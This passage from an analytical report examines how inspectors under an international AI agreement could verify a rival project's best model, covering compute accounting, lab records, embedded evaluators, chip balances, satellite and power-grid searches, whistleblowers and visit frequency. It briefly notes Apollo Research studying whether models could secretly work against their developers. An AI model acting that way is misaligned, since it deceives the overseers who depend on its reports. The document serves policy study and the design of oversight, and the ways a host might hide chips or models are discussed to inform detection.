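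He relies partly on OpenAI's records. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, AI agents at the company completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a working week unless the two sets of tasks are very different. Inspectors would probably learn more about how far a rival has automated research from such records than from a test score.

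### Asking where the computing time went

Inspectors can also work out how much computation the displayed model needed and compare it with how much the project's chips have done. If the chips did far more, the inspectors can ask what else the project made with them.

The following example uses the hypothetical hall and assumed figures throughout. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

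6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The hall performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so the run would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. Suppose the inspectors look at the past 180 days and the host's logs account for the hall's time as follows.

| Use of the hall (illustrative) | Days of the whole hall's time |
|---|---|
| Training the displayed model | 35 |
| Serving customers | 72 |
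| Experiments and failed runs | 36 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 18 |
| Unexplained | 19 |
| Total | 180 |

Nineteen days would be enough for a second training run a little over half as large as the first. That gap is worth asking about, but the estimate is too rough to prove that a hidden model exists. If the chips had performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second instead of 4 × 10¹⁴, the displayed model would have taken 46 days to train and the gap would shrink to 8 days. At 5 × 10¹⁴, training would have taken 28 days and the gap would grow to 26.

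A dishonest host would try to leave no days unexplained. If it had spent only 54 days serving customers but recorded 72, it would have hidden another 18. With the 19 unexplained days, that makes 37, enough for a training run slightly larger than the one on display. A power meter could expose false claims of idle time, but it would help much less in telling training from customer service.

Inspectors would do better to examine the largest jobs in the log one at a time. A large training run normally ties up thousands of chips for weeks, while most experiments are much smaller. If the log lists an "experiment" that used half the hall's chips for a month, inspectors can ask to see the weights it produced. They could also compare the chip time logged as serving customers with the number of questions those customers sent. These checks cover only the machines whose logs the inspectors have, so they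 would miss an undeclared cluster.

The comparison works better for enforcing a limit than for finding the best model. Suppose the agreed limit is 2 × 10²⁶ operations for any one model. The 19 unexplained days amount to about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is too little to hide a run above the limit, even if the host had used those days to continue training the displayed model, so the inspectors could accept the gap.

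A better model, though, need not have used more computation. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reported that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this. If one company can speed up that much through better methods, a project could train a stronger hidden model with the same computation as the displayed one, or less. It might also have copied or bought a model that someone else trained, in which case its own logs would contain no record of the training run.

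### Reading the records and questioning the staff

A project's managers must know which of its models is best to decide which to use, improve and sell, so the project probably has a table of scores. Asking for that table is likely the easiest useful request an inspector can make, and the inspector can use the other records to help check whether the host has removed a model from it.

METR received such scores during its study of Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what else it saw: figures on training compute, the efficiency of the company's methods, staff numbers, code changes, spending on AI agents over time, internal documents and surveys, and about 15 interviews. This is close to what an inspector checking a claim about the best model would want.

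Spending on AI agents may be the most useful of these. OpenAI says that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A company that tracks usage this closely can presumably tell which models its researchers used. Inspectors could then look for a model that appears in thousands of usage records but not in the declaration.

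To hide its best model from these records, a project would have to keep it off its ordinary systems, and so do without most of the model's help or confine it to a small group. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. People tend to overrate such gains, but even a much smaller one would be a lot to give up. The project would lose much less by hiding a model in the first few weeks after training, when few people have used it yet.

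METR understood that the names Anthropic gave it for the unreleased models were not the ones the company used internally. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for this, but an inspector who searched the company's messages for "Model 3" would find nothing. Inspectors would need the internal names or a way to match each name they were given to a file of weights.

Inspectors also have far too much to read. AI Frontiers, an online publication whose inspection proposal is described below, suggests that they use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search for possible violations. Outside agents seem much safer, because a company that controls the agent can influence what it overlooks.

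Interviews can lead inspectors to records they didn't know about, but the answers need checking. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Answers to narrow factual questions, such as which model an engineer used yesterday, should provide better evidence because inspectors can compare them with a log.

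Staff may also be afraid to answer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and thinks this could discourage others from talking to outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an employee who told a foreign inspector about a secret model would be taking a much bigger risk. An inspection agreement would have to protect people who answer truthfully, and it is hard to see how inspectors could enforce that protection after they leave the country.

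### Whole-lab inspection

The most ambitious plan combines all these methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (5 August 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read logs, code and messages, question employees, and track how the company uses its chips. The aim is for inspectors to see what the company's head of information security sees, without being able to change anything.

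AI Frontiers argues that governments could monitor a slowdown in AI development by sending inspectors, without waiting for better technology. It is responding to people who say a slowdown must wait because neither country would accept monitoring that leaked its secrets, and devices able to monitor chips without leaking secrets cannot yet withstand attack by a state. Companies already record experiments and computing jobs for their own purposes, so inspectors would mostly need permission to read those records. They could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether these were for forbidden research.

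AI Frontiers designed the scheme to enforce limits on activities such as autonomous AI research, and does not ask inspectors to certify a company's best model. But the same access would serve both purposes, because an inspector who can read a company's scores, usage records and messages has a good chance of learning about a model the company left out.

The obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that it would expose trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would change less than it seems, because the secrets already leak. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a determined state could bribe insiders or break into the network. On this view, if a country tried to race ahead in secret, its methods would soon leak to its rival anyway.

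This reply is only partly convincing. Stealing secrets takes time and yields fragments, while an inspector with access to the code could read it systematically and with the host's permission. Companies also act as though their secrets are still worth protecting. When METR submitted a roughly 100-page report on Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to thezvi. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld information from METR altogether.

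Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The second concern also applies to whole-lab inspection, because an inspector who learns the host's best methods could use them to speed up a rival. A working slowdown would reduce this danger, since the rival would be under the same limits and scrutiny. The danger would return if the agreement broke down, because the inspectors would still know the methods.

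Classified work, which AI Frontiers does not discuss, may be a bigger obstacle. A government might have a company build a model for its military or intelligence services, and neither the United States nor China is likely to show the other such a model. The two sides could agree to exempt some rooms and servers from inspection and measure only how much computation took place there. That would limit the size of any hidden training run but, as Anthropic's recent progress suggests, not the quality of the resulting model. A host could then put its best model in the exempt area, and inspectors could confirm at most that they had seen its best unclassified model.

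### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between states, but some companies have begun to admit outside researchers under their own rules. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside AI companies with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

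Outside access had been growing before that. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, much of the evidence was already in the public version. The 11-week study that ended in October 2026 went far deeper, although McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded evaluators.

Anthropic then gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications and may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. These terms restrict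 Anthropic much more than those of the earlier study, which allowed it to redact anything.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR, which is so far the only organization in the highest of the company's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already do business together, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties.

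OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which thezvi describes. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Goodfire will analyze models' inner workings.

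thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

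The wording of these agreements matters more than the number of evaluators when the claim is about a project's best model. OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce "selected" unreleased models and tells METR which reinforcement-learning run is its largest. An inspector would have to verify both the selection and the statement about the largest run, and none of the four assessments is set up to do that. The evaluators' job is to study safety, and a large enough selection of models may be all they need.

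Even full employee access might not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, because keeping up with its documents would take most of their time. That seems right for a general audit, but six people would have a better chance of answering a single question, such as whether staff are using an undeclared model.

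Evaluators with the same access as most employees could still never hear of a secret model, because companies restrict their most sensitive projects to people who need to know about them. Both companies' programmes are also voluntary. In early December, Amodei published a second essay on what AI legislation should contain, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, but for now the companies decide whom to admit and on what terms.

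### Auditing a company that may be lying

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much to rely on an auditor's findings. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization.

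AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more non-public information, make them less dependent on the company's statements and broaden the audit from individual models to the whole company. The wider scope helps prevent what they call an abstraction error, in which auditors examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. Inspectors would make this error if they tested a single model and declared it the project's best.

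At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Someone who has to confirm that a model is a rival's best needs this level of assurance, because the rival may have a strong reason to hide a better one. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organizationally feasible. They recommend research to make both possible, and early trials at the leading companies, beginning with AAL-3.

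This is hard to reconcile with AI Frontiers' view that inspectors could enforce detailed limits "without needing a single new invention". Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access. Brundage and colleagues envision private auditors working under negotiated terms, while AI Frontiers assumes that two governments have ordered their companies to open almost everything. More access would remove some obstacles to a high level of assurance, but it would not guarantee that the logs are complete or that every model appears in them.

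The two proposals also set different standards of success. The AI Frontiers proposal is meant to make it extremely difficult to carry out a large forbidden training run unnoticed, and inspectors could achieve that and still miss a good deal else. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks involves many people and leaves many records, so whole-lab inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. They would be much less likely to find a two-terabyte file that a handful of people had improved with little extra computation and stored elsewhere.

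## Searching for better assets that were not shown

The checks described so far take place at sites the host has opened to inspectors, but the project may have trained its best model somewhere else. To rule that out, inspectors have to account for all the advanced chips the project could be using and any building that could house them.

The search takes inspectors well beyond the project's own property, because AI developers rent much of their computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A developer can rent from any of them, or from a smaller company abroad. Outsiders sometimes can't tell who is using a data center even after studying it thoroughly, because rental deals are often secret, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Inspectors may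 therefore need information from data center owners who never agreed to an inspection.

### The chip balance

One way to start is with bookkeeping. Inspectors add up all the chips that manufacturers have made and sold, then subtract the ones they can explain:

chips unaccounted for = chips made and sold − chips declared and seen − chips retired

Since chips differ in speed, researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of calculation by that of an H100. By this measure, one of Google's newer TPU chips counts as about 2.3.

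Suppose manufacturers have sold 10 million H100-equivalents, which is also what AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimated the world's stock to be at the time. Inspectors have seen 9.5 million, and owners have scrapped 500,000, so the records account for every chip. But if the sales figure could be 2% too low, there may be 200,000 chips that nobody has seen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus held that many in March 2025, when it was the leading AI supercomputer. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 200,000 of them could train the trillion-parameter model from the previous section in about 17 days.

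This uncertainty comes from the sales figure, so inspecting the declared halls more carefully would not reduce it. The balance is a small difference between two very large numbers, and a slight error in either can be larger than the balance itself. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they account for uranium and plutonium.

The host can also hide chips by falsely reporting them as retired. If it reports an extra 1% of the 10 million chips as scrapped but keeps them running, it has hidden 100,000 chips. Inspectors could count a chip as retired only after seeing it destroyed, but owners would then have to store broken chips until an inspector came.

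Chips in transit make the search harder even if everyone is honest. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch generally assumes that chips enter use three months after they are sold. On that assumption, about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs alone would be in warehouses, trucks and unfinished data halls at any time, ten times the number in doubt in the example. Inspectors would have to follow the shipments or wait for them to arrive.

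### Using the latest estimate of the stock

Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, about twice the earlier figure of 10 million. With the same 2% error, about 404,000 would be in doubt.

That figure is out of date. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the stock has grown at the same rate since March, it reached roughly 37 million by early December, and a 2% error would be about 740,000. The largest AI data center by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI. The possible error is therefore smaller than the largest known site, unlike in March 2025, but the missing chips could still be enough for a leading project. The number that could be missing will grow with the industry unless the accounting gets more accurate each year.

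Outsiders also can't get the error close to 2%. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. Those are mostly estimates for particular chips and periods, and some of the errors should cancel in the sum, so the total is probably better known than its parts. But an error of 10% on 20.2 million would still leave 2 million in doubt, enough for nearly two sites the size of Colossus 2. Epoch also makes no deduction for retired chips and tracks only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). These omissions matter for a balance that has to be right to within a percent or two, though they matter little for describing an industry that grows this fast.

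Looking at one country could narrow the search, but the figures for China are among the weakest. Epoch estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If China holds a tenth of the 20.2 million, 2% of its share would be only about 40,000. However, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

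### Following the chips and the money

Inspectors could remove most of the error in the balance's starting figure, the number of chips sold, by using manufacturers' records. Epoch has to estimate sales from revenue, prices and press reports, but Nvidia presumably knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom. Inspectors could check its figures against the output of the factories that make the chips. Most of the burden would fall on the manufacturers, who would have to spend staff time and disclose who their customers are and what they buy.

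Sales records end with the first buyer. A chip may since have been resold, rented out or smuggled, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of chips already in use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that owners declare a chain of custody for their chips, which inspectors then confirm with visits and perhaps with cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. They also suggest asking the companies that supply data centers with other specialized parts. A hidden cluster also needs chillers and transformers, and the firms that sell them may not know that they are supposed to keep the sales secret.

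Customs records show where chips crossed a border, and Epoch uses them to estimate each country's share of the world's AI compute. They work well for correctly declared chips but miss chips shipped in unmarked boxes, as in the Super Micro case. Governments already pay to collect these records, so the extra expense is mostly for sharing and matching them. Matching is probably harder, because a shipment can pass through several countries and each has records for only part of the route.

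Estimates of smuggling show how large the gap can be. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's own model gave a somewhat higher estimate, though each median falls within the other's confidence interval. The Center's median for that one year is 70% of the 200,000 in the first example. The width of the range is more worrying, because people who have studied the trade closely can't say whether it amounts to a few server halls or a cluster the size of the original Colossus. Neither estimate would include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which Epoch leaves out because the practice is generally legal.

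Large sums of money are harder to hide than chips. Epoch puts the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a hidden cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents with similar hardware would need 170 megawatts and cost about $6.5 billion. An auditor with access to a company's accounts should notice that, but could easily miss a cluster of 5,000, which would cost about $160 million, if the company spends many billions a year on data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could forge the documents, although its accountants would then have to keep the secret. If a government paid for the cluster out of a secret budget, the company's books might not show it at all.

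### Looking for the buildings

Large AI data centers are easy to spot in satellite images. Epoch's analysts look for cooling units with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may have one of these but rarely has all three. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the analysts searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

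Epoch has used images, permits, company statements and news reports to locate an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute as of 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30–79%). In March, its dataset covered 26%, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch concentrates on large sites, on the United States and on data centers that opened in 2024 or later. Much of what it has left out is probably in ordinary buildings that nobody has studied yet, so the missing half is not evidence of concealment. But the 46% is also a poor guide to how well the search would work against a dishonest host. Most of these sites belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits and made no effort to conceal them. A government with a secret cluster would not announce it or apply for permits, and analysts usually need a lead of that kind to know where to point the satellite.

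A state with no leads on where to look could search the host's whole territory by satellite, without the host's permission. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so at an assumed $10 per square kilometre, one set of detailed images of the country would cost the searching state about $96 million. Analysts or software would then have to check every industrial building in the images, and the state would need new images as construction continued.

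A host could hide assets in two kinds of sites that are hard to identify in the images. Epoch says it is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, a site that size could hold nearly 120,000 H100-equivalents, so two could hold 200,000. Buildings without visible cooling equipment are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

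Satellite images also give only a rough idea of how much is inside a known site. Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, and thinks its estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times out of five. A declared campus estimated at 500 megawatts might therefore be 700. The extra 200 megawatts could be powering an undeclared cluster, which inspectors would have to find by walking through the buildings.

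Infrared images can show whether a building is giving off heat. Epoch sometimes uses thermal pictures from drones to tell when a data center has started operating, but a foreign inspector would need permission to fly a drone. Satellite images don't require permission but show less detail. A host could also hide the heat by releasing it into a river or putting the cluster beside a factory that is already hot.

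Inspectors could also search electricity records for clusters they were not shown. A cluster that draws 170 megawatts around the clock will appear in its power supplier's records, and a grid operator can list all its customers of that size. The list would also include aluminium smelters and steelworks, so inspectors would have to compare each customer's consumption with what it claims to produce. The utilities would do most of the work, and the host's government would have to order them to share their records. In China the state owns the big grid companies, so the inspected party would be supplying the evidence against itself. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in those records, although it would still have to buy gas from a supplier.

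In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider what a state can learn without its rival's cooperation. They think it can learn broadly what the rival is doing, such as how much it is investing in chips and power, but they don't think it can reliably learn in any detail what the rival is computing.

### Asking people and visiting suspicious places

Someone who helped build or run a hidden cluster might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many others, such as construction crews and suppliers' staff.

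Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. Both figures are illustrative, and the independence is doubtful, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch all of them. But they show how much the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could limit the work to a small, well-vetted group, and that AI systems may soon do much of the work that now takes hundreds of engineers. Those systems would have no contact with inspectors unless somebody arranged it.

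A formal programme could make employees more likely to report hidden assets. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can spot what is missing, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting doesn't identify anyone as an informer. They also suggest rewards, which would cost little compared with a cluster but might not make up for the risks to the informant. Intelligence services can recruit sources without such a programme, but they must pay for it themselves and risk a scandal if the host catches them.

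None of these methods proves that a suspicious building contains AI chips. To prove that, an agreement would need to allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the host has not declared. Inspectors who get inside can quickly tell whether the building holds AI chips, because a hall full of servers is easy to recognize. Even if the host has removed the chips, the cooling pipes and oversized power supply will still be there, and inspectors can ask what they were for.

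Challenge inspections can find hidden assets only if inspectors suspect the right sites. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors who relied on satellite images and public information to choose their targets "would struggle" to find data centers that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. Each visit also carries risks for both sides. The host has to open a place that may contain unrelated military secrets, and the inspecting state may reveal which of its sources led it there. A few visits that find nothing could make it politically difficult to request another. Inspectors would therefore probably request visits only when they had strong leads, and they might never get one if the host has good security.

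### How hard it is to hide a large project

AI Frontiers' case for whole-lab inspection is much more optimistic. It argues that few companies can make advanced chips and that chip factories are hard to hide, so the United States and China could confidently measure how many chips exist by auditing the major suppliers. They could then compare the total with what the known projects have declared, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

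Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, but partly because they doubt the search would succeed. They note that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that better methods of distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. In its *Summary*, their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that watching only large data centers would encourage cheaters to spread training over many small ones.

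Baker and colleagues are closer to this view than their remark about hidden data centers suggests. They treat satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a host can evade each of them. They put more trust in whistleblowers and in tracking chips from the factory, both of which could work even if the host divided its chips among small clusters. They think the weaker methods can still help by forcing the host to take risks. For example, a host that builds underwater to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees might reveal the project.

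The argument from concentrated supply seems right about future chips and large projects. If inspectors monitored the factories from now on, a host would find it very hard to divert 200,000 new chips without leaving a gap in the records. The argument is weaker for the millions of chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved to unknown places. It also assumes that both countries would give inspectors access to their suppliers' records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia's chips paused. American inspectors would therefore have to rely on the records of a company that is based in the country they are inspecting and has been under American sanctions for years.

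Critics also object that governments will not offer their classified sites for inspection. A host could declare how many chips such a site contains without letting anyone in, but inspectors could not clear those chips in the balance without seeing them. If classified sites held 1% of the 20.2 million chips, another 202,000 would be in doubt, however good the sales records were. One reply is that a refusal is itself informative, and that the other side could respond with sanctions or threats until it was let in. This may work for a site that everyone can see, but not for one whose existence is secret. It would also punish a state as severely for guarding an ordinary military computer as for hiding a forbidden one.

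Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route least likely to get it caught. For a claim about a project's best model, the weakest part is almost certainly the search for undeclared clusters. A better test of the chips on display would add very little until that search improved.

### Relying on the threat of sabotage

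Some people hope that deterrence would spare states from having to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate AI. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make such an attempt.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a state can't deter a rival's AI progress if it can't observe it. The state might see the rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new kind of model and find out too late. Arnold thinks chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. His example is the Chinese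 company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

He also argues that progress could come too fast for intelligence services to react, that development will happen at many sites, and that spying to watch a rival looks the same as spying to steal its work. A state that fears sabotage has an extra reason to hide its best project and spread false reports that it is behind.

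This objection applies to inspections too, but an inspector who suspects the wrong building only wastes a visit and annoys the host, while a state that sabotages the wrong building may start a war. A state therefore needs better information before sabotage than an inspector needs before a visit, and has to get it without the host's help. Arnold does not reject deterrence, and recommends tracking more signs of progress and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. Deterrence might also work against a cautious rival even if detecting a violation were only fairly likely, but it would do little to deter a state that is confident in its secrecy.

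### How small a hidden cluster could be

A project might need far fewer hidden chips than the 200,000 considered so far to have a better model than the one it displays.

The model in the previous section took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. One H100 working at the assumed speed for 180 days performs about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations, so a hidden cluster of about 19,300 chips could repeat the training in that time. It would need fewer chips if its methods were better than those used for the displayed model. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the requirement by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

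| How far the hidden methods are ahead | Chips, halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 19,300 | 19,300 | 19,300 |
| One year | 10,700 | 6,800 | 3,700 |
| Two years | 5,900 | 2,400 | 700 |

The table gives the number of H100s that could match the displayed model in 180 days, and more would produce a better one. The figures are illustrative, and the last row is the least reliable. Ho and colleagues measured how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and progress on today's harder tasks may have been faster or slower. Some improvements may also work only in large training runs. A team that wanted to be a year ahead would first have to run experiments to discover the better methods, though it could perhaps do this in the declared hall and log the experiments as something else.

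At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the middle figure of 6,800 chips corresponds to about 6 megawatts and $220 million. That is far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch starts to miss sites, and the power use would not stand out in an industrial town. The 6,800 chips are also about one in 3,000 of the 20.2 million, so a balance would have to be accurate to 0.03% to detect the loss. Even a balance for a single company would need to be very accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and 6,800 would be 0.4% of that.

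The hidden chips could also be spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart write that a modest site of, for example, 5,000 chips could join others in a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Harack and colleagues plan on the assumption that developers will be able to spread training over distant sites with almost no loss of efficiency. If that assumption turns out to be too pessimistic, the host will have to keep its hidden chips together, which will make them somewhat easier to find.

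A project could use even fewer chips by copying the displayed model and continuing to train it in secret. If 10% more training computation were enough to make the model clearly better, the hidden cluster would need about 1,900 chips for 180 days. The project could then run the finished model on just the four servers mentioned earlier, which have 32 chips in total.

These small clusters matter less if no agreement limits the declared ones. Without a limit, the computing capacity of the largest data center doubles about every seven months, according to Epoch. A project that trains its displayed models on clusters like that would gain little from 6,800 hidden chips, because the extra computation on its declared clusters would soon outweigh a year's lead in methods. Its best model is probably on its biggest machines, which inspectors have a good chance of finding.

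A limit changes this because the displayed model stops growing while methods keep improving, so the hidden cluster needed to beat it gets smaller each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely, and say that slowing the growth would take rules on making and buying chips and perhaps on costly experiments with algorithms. In the meantime, inspectors could make the more modest claim that they had found no sign of a hidden cluster above a certain size, and give the chance that they would have missed one. With good supplier records, that size might be tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to lower it every year for the finding to mean the same thing, which would make the search more expensive.

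## How often to return, and the staff and access it takes

Suppose inspectors test the chips, see the project's best model, search as well as they can for anything better, and reach the right conclusion. Because the project keeps training, their conclusion holds only until that training produces a better model.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

An inspector's finding about which chips a site holds stays accurate for a fairly long time. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, the H200 in 2024 and the B200 around the end of 2024, and it now aims to release a new generation every year. A project also has to install and connect new chips before it can use them, and inspectors who know the site would probably notice that work.

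Models change much faster. The OpenAI models that set new records between December 2024 and April 2026 were released about nine weeks apart, according to a 2026 table from Epoch AI. A company's best internal model may change at other times. Anthropic's three unreleased models of 2026, for example, finished training a month or two apart. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a comparison of past inspection regimes for Uppsala University. They presumably mean larger advances, since even six months is nearly three times as long as nine weeks.

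Call the average life of a best model τ and the time between visits V. Suppose a replacement is equally likely to come at any moment, however long the current model has lasted. The chance that a finding still holds t weeks after the visit is then e^(−t/τ). Averaging this over the time from one visit to the next gives (τ/V)(1 − e^(−V/τ)), and for the rest of the time the finding is out of date:

share of time out of date = 1 − (τ/V)(1 − e^(−V/τ))

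The table applies the formula to a new best model every 9 weeks, a larger advance every 26 weeks and a new best chip every 52 weeks. The results are illustrative, because they depend on the assumption that replacements come at random.

| Time between visits | Best model (τ = 9 weeks) | Larger advance (τ = 26 weeks) | Best chip (τ = 52 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 57% | 37% |
| 13 weeks | 47% | 21% | 12% |
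| 4 weeks | 19% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 week | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Yearly visits would therefore leave the other side wrong about the project's best model roughly five-sixths of the time. Slow paperwork makes this worse. If inspectors take two weeks to write a report, it has a 20% chance of being out of date when they deliver it.

Companies plan their training runs, so replacements don't come at random. If a better model arrived exactly every nine weeks, and visits were timed independently of that schedule, the finding would be out of date 91% of the time under yearly visits and 22% under four-weekly ones. These figures are slightly worse than those in the table but lead to the same conclusion.

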